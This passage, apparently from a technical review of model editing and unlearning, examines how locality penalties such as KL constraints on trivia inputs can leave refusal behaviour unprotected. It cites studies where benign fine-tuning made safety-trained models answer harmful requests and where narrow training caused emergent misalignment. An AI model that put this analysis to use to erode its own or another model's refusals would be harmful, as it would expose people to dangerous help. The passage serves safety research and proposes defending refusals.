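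This probably contributed to the failure where an edit about Mexico's president also changed the model's answer about its vice president. Before the edit, the model, a small T5 fine-tuned on Natural Questions, had named Yadier Benjamin Ramos as vice president. That answer was also wrong, so a test that counted only lost accuracy would have missed the change. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that their locality examples were "not challenging enough" and suggest looking for harder ones.

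In editing, a hard negative is an out-of-scope input that closely resembles the edit input. If the edit input is "Who is the president of Mexico?", hard negatives include "Who is the vice president of Mexico?" and "Who is the president of Brazil?" A common way to find them is to turn every question into a vector with a separate language model and pick the questions whose vectors are closest to the edit input's.

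Gangadhar and Stratos tested the effect of adding both random and similar facts to ordinary fine-tuning. They trained on the edits together with true facts that should stay the same, using cross-entropy on the correct answers rather than a KL penalty. For 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, they added 15 variants of each edit prompt, made by prepending random text, and 20 random facts from the data set. The last column below is the percentage of neighboring prompts on which the old answer was still more likely than the edit target.

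| Training data | Edit success | Generality | Neighboring facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Edits only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Edits and prompt variants | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| Edits, prompt variants and random facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |

The random facts recovered about three quarters of the lost locality and barely reduced edit success. When Gangadhar and Stratos trained only layers 3 to 5, random facts raised the score on neighboring facts from 54.2% to 80.2%, close to the original model's score.

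Random facts from CounterFact are a much better source of near inputs than random questions. The data set uses a limited number of relations, such as which company makes a product, so with 10,000 edits in one run, many random facts will share a relation with some edit.

Random facts work less well when edits are made one at a time. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos replaced them with the 15 facts most similar to the edited fact and report that this helped. They suggest that fine-tuning on so few examples is more sensitive to the choice of examples. Their version scored 69.0% on neighboring facts, compared with 40.4% for plain fine-tuning, though it also included the prompt variants and computed the loss only on the answer.

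Adding neighboring facts doesn't help every editing method. Gangadhar and Stratos also added them to SWEA⊕OS, which detects the subject of an edit and leaves the model unchanged when a prompt is about something else. The score on neighboring facts rose only from 79.0% to 79.4%.

### What makes two inputs close

Research on machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose specified information, suggests that the form of the question matters more in determining a fact's closest neighbors than a shared topic or related people. Unlearning methods use a "retain set" of examples on which the model's behavior should stay the same, which serves the same purpose as the locality inputs in editing.

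*Opt-Out* (2024) takes the usual approach of building the retain set from people and things linked to the targets that the model should forget. Its retain set has 90,954 examples about 144 neighbors of 20 targets.

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared this approach with an alternative. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 150 questions and answers about ten famous people, then looked at three sets of other questions. If the model had to forget when J. K. Rowling was born, the sets would contain questions like these:

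- Domain neighbors: "On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot?" (another writer)
- Entity neighbors: "What was Emma Watson's first lead role?" (an actor linked to Rowling)
- Same-form questions: "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

To identify questions of the same form, Chang and Lee replaced all names and dates with placeholders and counted the single-character changes needed to turn one question into the other. They required a similarity of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the questions in the other two sets at 0.4 or below.

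Without any protection, performance fell most on the same-form questions under all four unlearning methods tested, even when the questions were reworded. The first-order formula for spillover suggests that this may be because questions of the same form use many of the same weights in the same way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports a matching effect in the other direction. Training an unlearned model on harmless text can bring the forgotten material back, and text with a similar structure does this even when the topic is different. The paper attributes this to similar internal representations and gradients.

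Chang and Lee then used each set in turn as the retain set and tested the model on all three. They tuned every unlearning method to forget roughly the same amount. The table covers the runs in which the retain set was used in a KL penalty. It gives the percentage drop, averaged over the four methods, in a score that combines the accuracy, confidence and wording of the answers.

| Retain set | Drop on domain neighbors | Drop on entity neighbors | Drop on same-form questions |
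| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain neighbors | 62.1% | 59.4% | 63.9% |
| Entity neighbors | 59.6% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Same-form questions | 53.8% | 53.8% | 58.3% |

The same-form questions gave the best protection in every column, beating the next-best retain set by about six points each time. They even protected the domain and entity sets better than the domain and entity neighbors did. But even in the best case the model lost more than half its score, so the choice of retain set only modestly affected the total damage.

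The advantage was also less general with ordinary cross-entropy on the correct answers. Same-form questions did much better on their own set, with a drop of 46.8% compared with 61% or more for the others, but entity neighbors did slightly better on the other two sets.

In all nine pairings, cross-entropy preserved at least as much as the KL penalty. That may be because Chang and Lee put the changed model first in the divergence. This order does little to restore an answer whose probability has already collapsed, which is common in unlearning. Their results therefore don't show that cross-entropy would beat a KL penalty in the order that most editors use.

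Editing replaces an answer instead of destroying it, so these effects may differ in size when a model is edited. The Mexico error still fits the pattern, because the two questions share both form and topic. A developer choosing hard negatives for that edit should probably include questions like "Who is the president of Brazil?" as well as questions about Mexican politics.

### When the protected inputs are too close

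Searching for the most similar questions can also turn up inputs that are inside the edit's scope. "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" is very close to the prime minister edit, and its answer should change. If it is among the locality inputs, the penalty pushes the model to keep the old answer. Suppose the original model gave "True" a probability of 0.95 and the edited model correctly gives "False" a probability of 0.95. The KL divergence on that input is then large, at 0.9 · ln 19, or about 2.65 nats.

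Similarity alone can't separate these cases. The question "Is Boris Johnson a private citizen?", from Mitchell and colleagues, is less similar to the edit than the question about Mexico's vice president is, but the edit determines its answer. A person or a program has to check each candidate against the facts before it goes into the pool. This check matters most for editors like PropMEND that train on an edit's consequences, because carelessly chosen hard negatives would directly counteract that training.

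*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how large the downside is when the constrained inputs are very close to the edit prompt. It adds a KL penalty to AlphaEdit that uses noisy copies of the edit prompt itself. The method makes these copies by adding random noise to the input vectors that represent the tokens of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. It then penalizes the divergence between the original and edited models' next-token distributions on each noisy copy. To save time, it compares only the 10 most likely tokens at first and the 50 most likely later on.

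On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact edits, this raised the score on neighboring facts from 77.24% to 80.04% and lowered generality from 91.80% to 90.35%. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL also gained about two points on neighboring facts and lost about one on generality. On Llama, the score for whether longer generated text reflects the edit also fell, from 32.12 to 30.32.

Liu, Chen and colleagues then varied the settings on Llama. Edit success stayed above 98% throughout.

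| Change in setting | Neighboring facts | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise reduced from 0.5 to 0.1, so the copies are closer | 77.65% → 80.32% | 90.90% → 90.15% |
| Penalty coefficient raised from 0.1 to 1.0 | 78.34% → 80.47% | 90.40% → 89.35% |
| Noisy copies increased from 1 to 10 | 78.34% → 78.17% | 90.40% → 90.70% |

Moving the constraint closer to the edit prompt or making it stronger protects neighboring facts better but holds back the edit a little more. Edit scores fall by only about one point, less than one might expect from penalizing changes so near the prompt. However, generality here means success on rephrasings, which the edit loss promotes directly. The edit loss does not promote the consequences of the edited fact, so they could suffer more without affecting these scores.

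### Behaviors that are rare in the pool

Refusals pose the opposite problem, because harmful requests look nothing like a typical edit. Suppose 0.1% of the inputs in a pool are harmful requests that the original model refuses. A training run that draws 1,000 inputs at random has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of drawing none of them. Mitchell and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline drew at most 100 inputs per edit, and with 100 the chance is 90%.

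Drawing more inputs makes refusals more likely to appear in the sample, but it doesn't increase their weight in the average penalty. If refusal prompts make up 0.1% of inputs and an edit shifts the output by 2 nats on each of them and nowhere else, it adds 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats to the average penalty, whether the run draws 1,000 inputs or a million. With λ = 10, which is equivalent to MEND's setting, the loss rises by 0.02. Raising the edit target's probability from 0.85 to 0.867 would offset this increase.

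If refusal prompts make up 5% of the inputs, the same shift adds 0.1 to the average penalty and 1.0 to the loss. To offset that, the edit would have to raise its target's probability from 0.31 to 0.85. A run of 1,000 draws would also include about 50 refusal prompts, so it would almost certainly detect the shift.

A limit of 0.01 nats on the average wouldn't prevent this either. If refusals make up 0.1% of the pool and the other outputs stay the same, every refusal could shift by up to 10 nats, compared with 0.2 nats if they make up 5%.

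Averaging over the tokens of each answer further reduces the shift's contribution to the penalty. If the whole shift occurs at the first token of a 100-token refusal, a 0.1% share adds only 0.00002.

When the pool consists entirely of trivia questions, it contains no refusals, so drawing more samples from it doesn't help. For example, *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes its retain set from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and evaluates the results on that set and on questions about real authors and world facts. The same problem applies to editors trained and tested on zsRE questions.

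### More data or different data

A larger sample does little good if it is more of the same. About 50 Wikipedia samples protected CrispEdit's general scores as well as 100,000 did. Ikram and colleagues also measured how the number of samples affected the 3,000 zsRE edits themselves:

| Wikipedia samples | Reliability | Generality | IFEval | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 46.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
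| 10 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| 500 | 78.4 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 55.5 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

The first few hundred samples improved the edits too. Ikram and colleagues explain that a model that can still write fluently and follow instructions gives cleaner answers, including to questions about the edits. But going from 500 to 100,000 samples lowered generality by about ten points, possibly because the method then finds more directions in which the outputs are sensitive and blocks more of the edit.

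*RA$^2$* (2026), a paper on unlearning, also reports that a small sample can protect a general score about as well as a larger one. The retain set ranged from 25 to 500 distinct Wikipedia passages, and the smaller sets were repeated to keep the total amount of training the same. Accuracy on MMLU was 56.03% with 25 passages and 56.56% with 500. At sizes in between, it varied by up to four points with no clear trend.

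General benchmarks like MMLU can also miss losses of knowledge closely related to the edit. *RA$^2$* uses reference points, called anchors, to preserve knowledge adjacent to what the model is forgetting. Reducing the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512 lowered accuracy on one test of adjacent knowledge from 41.77% to 36.95% but left ordinary MMLU accuracy almost unchanged.

The kind of data matters more. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a penalty computed on general instructions preserved general abilities far better than one computed on the training answers.

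Gangadhar and Stratos had a related problem. Their random facts were short statements, and training on them improved results on neighboring facts but damaged longer text. A fluency score, which falls when the model repeats itself, was 622 for the original GPT-J, 551 after training on edits and prompt variants, and 352 after they added the random facts. Adding a loss on random Wikipedia text, with a weight of 0.1, raised fluency to 609 and lowered the combined score for edit success, generality and neighboring facts only from 86.5 to 84.8.

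These experiments suggest that even a few dozen examples of a behavior might be useful if the penalty gives them enough weight. However, none of the experiments tested refusals, and none added or removed harmful requests while keeping everything else fixed.

### Giving each behavior its own share or limit

A developer can ensure that rare inputs carry enough weight in the penalty by sorting the inputs into groups, such as factual questions, general instructions and refusals. The simplest scheme gives each group a fixed share of every batch, however common it is in the data. If each batch of 20 inputs includes one refusal prompt, refusals always make up 5% of the batch. Multiplying the penalty on rare inputs by 50 would give them the same average weight, but most batches would have no refusals and a few would have a very large penalty, which makes training unstable.

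With fixed shares, a small change in a large group can still outweigh a big change in a small one. A separate limit for each group prevents this:

minimize the edit loss subject to KL_g ≤ δ_g for every group g

where KL_g is the average divergence in group g. The update rule for λ under a single limit still works, with a separate coefficient for each group. A developer can set a tight limit for refusals and a looser one for casual conversation. The cost is that every update needs a reasonable estimate for every group, and if the limits are too strict, no successful edit may satisfy them all.

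The remaining option is to penalize only the group with the largest divergence:

edit loss + λ · max over g of KL_g

Concentrating the penalty on the worst group requires no separate limits, but it treats all groups as equally important and is sensitive to mistakes in the pool. If a group of hard negatives includes questions whose answers should change, a successful edit will make that group the worst one, and the penalty will concentrate on undoing the edit.

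An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Edit A barely affects trivia but disrupts refusals, while edit B changes both slightly:

| Measure, in nats | Edit A | Edit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL on trivia | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| KL on refusals | 2.000 | 0.020 |
| Average with 0.1% refusals | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Average with 5% refusals | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Worst group | 2.000 | 0.020 |

When refusals make up 0.1% of the inputs, the average penalty favors edit A by a factor of nearly seven. When they make up 5%, it favors edit B by a factor of five. The worst-group penalty favors B by a factor of 100, and a limit of 0.05 nats for each group would rule out A and allow B.

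KnowledgeEditor, MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit all average over a single pool, so their results don't show how well group limits or worst-group penalties work for editing. The nearest evidence comes from unlearning, where *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) argues that changing the gradients works better than rebalancing the losses. Its method, SAGO, combines the forgetting and retaining gradients so that the update never points against the retain gradient. On a test of removing hazardous biology knowledge, the model recovered 96.0% of its original MMLU performance with SAGO and 44.6% when the two losses were added, with a similar amount of forgetting. PCGrad, an older method that also removes conflicts between gradients, reached 94.0%.

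An editor could apply this idea to each group separately, but not with a KL penalty alone, because that penalty's gradient is zero at the first step and so can't conflict with the edit's gradient. The SAGO result used cross-entropy loss on the retain set, and that loss has a nonzero gradient from the start.

All of these schemes depend on how the developer defines the groups. If "refusals" is one group that covers 100 kinds of harmful request in equal numbers, a 2-nat shift on one kind adds only 0.02 nats to the group's average, which is within a limit of 0.05.

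## Why refusals can change while the penalty stays small

Researchers have measured how editing affects truthfulness, toxicity and bias, but there appears to be no published test of how often a chat model still refuses harmful requests after benign edits by MEND or a similar editor network. The argument that such edits could weaken refusals is therefore based on related experiments, mostly with ordinary fine-tuning, and on the geometry of the penalty.

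### Truthfulness and toxicity scores

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) applied up to 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. It then ran two safety tests, neither of which measures refusals. TruthfulQA checks whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen checks whether it can tell hateful statements from harmless ones.

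MEND trains with a KL penalty on unrelated inputs, and ROME applies one to a single prompt about the subject of the edit. MEMIT's weight update has no KL penalty, but its standard code uses the same one as ROME in an earlier step, which computes the edited layer's target output. The table gives some of the results for the chat models, in percent, along with their MMLU scores.

| Model | Editor and number of edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
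| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | none | 45.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 |
| | MEMIT, 100 | 44.9 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| | MEND, 100 | 47.3 | 30.4 | 51.5 |
| | MEND, 1,000 | 47.3 | 29.5 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | none | 53.5 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| | ROME, 50 | 41.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| | MEMIT, 50 | 53.3 | 38.1 | 47.7 |
| | MEMIT, 100 | 0 | 23.5 | 58.4 |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that even a few dozen edits can compromise safety. The ToxiGen scores are weak evidence for this. After 100 MEMIT edits, Mistral could no longer answer any MMLU questions, yet its ToxiGen score had risen by more than nine points. Several other badly damaged models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These add up to 100%, so each of those models probably gave the same verdict every time. Always giving the more common verdict would then score 56.67%, which is higher than either unedited chat model scored.

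The TruthfulQA results are more informative. On Llama, 100 MEMIT edits cut the score by 5.5 points and left MMLU almost unchanged, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. But the edits were false statements from CounterFact, and learning them may alone have lowered the score.

MEND is trained with a KL penalty, and its scores hardly moved in 1,000 edits, but the paper doesn't report whether the edits worked. By contrast, when Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested MEND on GPT-J in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, the model forgot earlier edits almost at once, new edits stopped working, and performance on ordinary language tasks collapsed suddenly. The results may differ because MEND's edits to Llama had very little effect of any kind. After 100 of them, the base version of Llama still gave the same solution to a sample math problem, word for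 word.

### Bias after fine-tuning and MEND

In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) studied which other facts an edit disturbs. They edited biographical facts in GPT-J with constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT, then asked the model about other properties of the same person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Edited property | Tested property | Before | Constrained fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
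| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place of birth | Field of work | 22 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Gender | Field of work | 24 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18 | 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28 | 27 | 11 | 20 |

After MEND edited a person's gender in the model, the model almost never gave that person's correct field of work. MEND's KL penalty did not prevent this, perhaps because randomly drawn locality inputs rarely concern the person in the edit.

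Halevy and colleagues also tested facts about other people and grouped the results by race, region and gender. Constrained fine-tuning generally lowered the model's confidence in correct answers the most. With MEND, editing one person's citizenship lowered confidence in the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from African and Asian countries, but had a weaker effect for citizens of North American countries. An average over all locality inputs would hide such a difference.

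An important weakness of these results, mentioned in a footnote, is that in a spot check constrained fine-tuning often failed to make the edit and MEND often left the model writing incoherent text. The human raters who found more sexism and xenophobia in longer descriptions looked only at text from MEMIT-edited models. GPT-J is also a base model, so it has no trained refusals that editing could remove.

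### What the tests leave out

The choice of models partly explains why nobody seems to have measured refusals. Gupta and colleagues point out that the papers introducing MEND, ROME and MEMIT all edited base models. Later work on safety has concentrated on deliberate misuse. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews only harms from malicious edits, and *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also studies malicious edits. Such edits can affect refusals, but they install harmful content, unlike an edit about the prime minister.

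Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 benign CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested something the usual tests don't measure, which is when the model answers from memory and when it follows a document that contradicts it. The clearest case used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices, with settings chosen only for edit success and locality. MMLU was 62.75% both before and after the edits. But when each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. None of these questions concerned an edited subject.

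A model can pass the usual checks while an untested behavior gets much worse. But the edits did other damage too, roughly tripling perplexity, and the study didn't measure refusals.

The best evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning safety-trained models on 100 benign examples raised the share of harmful requests they answered from near zero to as much as 85.7%. A single factual edit is a much smaller change than this fine-tuning, but a long run of edits may not be.

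### A model with three weights

In a small invented model, a refusal can change while the penalty stays at zero. The model has three weights, and each prompt is a list of three numbers that measure how strongly the prompt's score depends on each weight. Changing the weights by d = (d₁, d₂, d₃) raises the score of a prompt x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) by d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + d₃x₃.

| Prompt | Numbers | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
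| First trivia question | (1, 0, 0) | locality input |
| Second trivia question | (0, 1, 0) | locality input |
| Edit input | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | score must rise by 4 |
| Harmful request | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | refusal margin of 2 |

The refusal margin m is the log odds of refusing rather than complying, so the probability of a refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 2 gives an 88% chance of refusal. We assume that the margin falls by as much as the harmful request's score rises, which would happen if the edit made direct answers more likely in general.

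Without a locality penalty, the smallest weight change that makes the edit is (2.4, 0, 3.2), because 0.6 · 2.4 + 0.8 · 3.2 = 4. It raises the score of the first trivia question by 2.4 and does not change the second. The score of the harmful request rises by 0.6 · 3.2 = 1.92, so the margin drops to 0.08 and the probability of a refusal falls to 52%.

Now suppose that neither trivia question may change at all. The first two weights then can't move, so the whole edit must come from the third, and the change is (0, 0, 5), since 0.8 · 5 = 4. The harmful request gains 0.6 · 5 = 3, its margin falls to −1, and the model refuses only 27% of the time.

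The KL penalty is exactly zero after the second edit, yet that edit does more harm than the first. On the harmful request, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 nats with the constraint and 0.30 without it. The constraint shifted the edit from a weight that the harmful request doesn't use to one that it does.

A softer penalty has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose the editor still raises the edit input's score by 4, but minimizes the squared length of the weight change plus λ times the squared score changes on the two trivia questions. For small changes, a KL penalty behaves much like the penalty on squared score changes.

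| λ | Weight change | Rise on first trivia question | Refusal margin | Probability of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (2.40, 0, 3.20) | 2.40 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 1 | (1.46, 0, 3.90) | 1.46 | −0.34 | 42% |
| 10 | (0.32, 0, 4.76) | 0.32 | −0.85 | 30% |
| No change allowed | (0, 0, 5.00) | 0 | −1.00 | 27% |

As λ rises, locality on the trivia questions improves and the refusal gets weaker. A developer who chose λ using only the first trivia question would pick the setting where the refusal is weakest.

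The outcome depends on where the harmful request overlaps with the edit. If the request's numbers were (0.8, 0.6, 0), the unconstrained edit would again cut the margin by 1.92, but the constrained edit would leave it at 2. With (0, 0.8, −0.6), the constrained edit would strengthen the refusal by raising the margin to 5. The example shows that refusals can change a lot even when the penalty is zero, and that a stricter penalty can make the change worse. It doesn't show how often this happens in real models.

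### Do real updates overlap with refusals?

If updates pointed in random directions, they would hardly ever affect refusals, because a small number of directions in a model's weight space seem to account for most of its sensitivity on safety prompts. In a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 such directions, on average only about one eight-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie in those directions.

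Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from this argument and ask why benign fine-tuning breaks refusals anyway. They first show that if the original model already behaves ideally on a set of safety prompts, the performance that fine-tuning loses on those prompts equals the average KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) over them. The formula doesn't include the divergence on the training data or any other sample.

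One proposed explanation for the damage is that training follows a curved path. The first step may avoid the sensitive directions, but the gradient changes as the weights move and can turn toward them. If it does, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it is proportional to t⁴ early in training. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16.

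This is a problem for methods that choose a set of safe directions once and keep using it, because a direction that was harmless for the original model may not be harmless after 1,000 edits. The argument applies less directly to MEND, which makes each edit in a single step, although a sequence of MEND edits also forms a path.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity on safety prompts is concentrated in few directions. They also fine-tuned models on seven data sets and scored how much each weight change overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the data sets that broke safety from those that didn't, with one exception. When they used LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to whether safety broke. They did not measure how the gradient turns because that required too much computation, so that step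 remains a theoretical result that depends on its assumptions.

Guo and colleagues' results are harder to fit with a simple overlap account. They compared three sets of benign training examples: one whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, one whose gradients conflicted little, and one chosen at random. All three sets broke refusals to a similar degree. Under the three-weight model, the low-conflict examples should do less damage, at least for a single small step. Either the overlap develops during training, as Springer and colleagues argue, or something else makes refusals fragile.

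### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

One possible explanation is that a refusal is largely decided in its first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and it began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". This suggests that the base model could already continue a refusal once it was given the opening.

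Safety training seems to work mainly by supplying the opening words of a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the chat and base models on harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this pattern comes from the usual training methods and is not inevitable. A staged training schedule suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method.

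Guo and colleagues traced the same effect inside a model. At the first answer position, they took the highest raw score among a set of refusal tokens and subtracted the highest among a set of compliance tokens. This difference, which is much like the margin in the three-weight example, was positive before benign fine-tuning and negative afterward. The refusal score still rose through the layers as before, but the compliance score now rose higher. The fine-tuned model had apparently kept its ability to recognize a harmful request. Starting its answers with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful answers.

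The size of the shift needed to change a refusal depends on the request. If the log odds of refusing are 0.5, a shift of one unit lowers the probability of a refusal from 62% to 38%, at a KL divergence of only 0.12 nats. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time, a shift of two units still leaves it refusing 99.3% of the time. Small edits should therefore affect borderline requests first, and a test that uses only blatantly harmful ones could miss the change.

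Qi and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first five answer tokens. Their method reduces the gradient at a token once its probability has risen above the original model's. When the probability has risen by a factor of 2.7, the gradient is 24% of its normal size at the second to fifth tokens and 95% at later tokens. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered after training on harmless data. Before training, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 1.5% and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT answered 1.8%.

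| Training data | Llama, ordinary | Llama, early tokens limited | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, early tokens limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Math problems | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The limit removed most of the damage on Llama. It lowered math accuracy by about four points and had little effect on the other tasks. Gemma was barely affected to begin with, so the fragility varies a lot between models.

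The training data contained no harmful requests, yet constraining how answers to harmless prompts begin still protected refusals. This is some of the best evidence against being too pessimistic about locality penalties, because a penalty on trivia questions might also offer some protection if the directions that control how an answer begins are shared across prompts.

Factual editing is a harder case. The edit target is often only a few tokens long, so almost the whole edit happens at the positions where Qi and colleagues' method limits change. A strict limit at those positions would work against the edit, but a loose one might not protect refusals. Nobody appears to have tried the method on factual edits.

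### Trivia questions often lack the chat format

Chat software places special markers around each message, including one that opens the model's reply. Most locality inputs are questions or passages without these markers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal separating harmful from harmless requests is much clearer at the tokens that open the reply than at the last token of the text generated so far. Inserting an ordinary token, such as a line break, was far less effective than inserting the opening tokens.

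A penalty computed on plain trivia never compares the two models at those opening tokens. In the three-weight example, the third number could stand for the chat format. If the edit and the harmful request both use that format but the trivia questions don't, the penalty doesn't limit changes to the weight that the edit and the request share.

The same reasoning suggests that the format matters less when the edit input is plain text too, like the questions in zsRE and the unfinished statements in CounterFact, because the edit would then depend less on the weights that respond to the markers. This is all inferred from where the signal appears. No experiment seems to have measured refusals using the same locality inputs with and without the chat format.

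### Many edits can damage the whole model

After thousands of edits, a model may stop refusing harmful requests because it can no longer produce coherent text, in which case it doesn't help with them either. When Li, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET (a method related to MEMIT), the models returned empty strings or random characters.

The damage can build up slowly or come from one bad edit. Gupta and colleagues found a gradual decline with constrained fine-tuning on GPT-J. With ROME, a slow decline ended in an abrupt collapse, which they traced to single "disabling" edits. These edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did.

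General damage is well documented, and Anand found that the usual editing scores can miss it. After 1,000 edits, three of the five tested model-editor combinations fell to chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal.

However, this can't be the whole explanation. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, refusals collapsed while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Anand also compared editing with adding random noise to the same layers. MEMIT left the MMLU score at 60.5%, yet it harmed the model's judgment of documents more than noise strong enough to cut the score from 62.75% to 37.25%. Editing can evidently disturb a particular behavior more than its effect on general ability would suggest.

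### Training may favor a broad change

The remaining explanation is that a broad change in behavior may be easier to learn than a narrow one. The main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from losing refusals. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned one may also give harmful answers to innocent questions.

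Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution is more efficient and stable than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and describe their own search for a narrow solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They tried this on only one data set, and a different training loss might have worked.

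Their measurements also suggest how the change spreads. Training moved the model's internal representations of the financial prompts and the test prompts in similar directions, more so when the two sets of prompts overlapped before training. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also reports more spread between prompts with the same functional structure. This kind of overlap is close to the one that drives the three-weight example, so the two explanations may partly describe the same thing.

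For a factual edit, the broad change might be a habit of answering every question directly and briefly. A locality penalty computed on trivia would do little to discourage this habit, because the original model already answers trivia that way. The habit would make a difference on harmful requests, which the original model refuses.

That step is speculative. Most of the experiments used deliberately harmful answers, which obviously differ from a corrected fact. As a partial exception, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-rated ones. The effect may also be less robust than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the data. For instance, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost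 immediately, but most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in response length.

### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results after benign edits to a chat model. If the damage is mainly at the first few tokens, starting the edited model's answers with a refusal phrase should restore most refusals. If the cause is the sample's lack of chat formatting, putting the same trivia questions into that format should reduce the damage, even with no harmful requests added. If the cause is general damage, refusals should fail only when other abilities do. If the cause is a broad habit of answering directly, normally cautious or lengthy replies to harmless prompts should change too.

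The three-weight account leads to the most specific prediction, which is that tightening a penalty on trivia should sometimes make refusals worse, even though the edit is equally successful and locality on trivia improves. A developer could test this by varying λ and measuring the refusal margin at the first answer token on a fixed set of harmful requests.

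## Including refusals in the constraint

The obvious remedy is to include harmful requests among the locality inputs. No one appears to have published a test of this with factual edits. The closest experiments fine-tune models on hundreds or thousands of examples from a narrow domain, many of them deliberately harmful. This is a much bigger intervention than editing a single fact, such as the name of a prime minister.

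### Building the refusal group

A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect harmful requests in several categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and include borderline ones. For each, write a harmless request that resembles it. "How do I pick my neighbor's lock?" could go with "How does a pin tumbler lock work?"
2. Put every request in the model's chat format, including the markers that open its reply.
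3. Have the original model answer each request, and save its replies.
4. During each edit, compute the KL divergence between the two models along the saved replies, with extra weight on the first tokens.
5. Give the harmful requests their own limit, and the harmless look-alikes another, so that good results on trivia can't hide a change in either.
6. Keep a few whole categories out of the constraint and use them only for testing.

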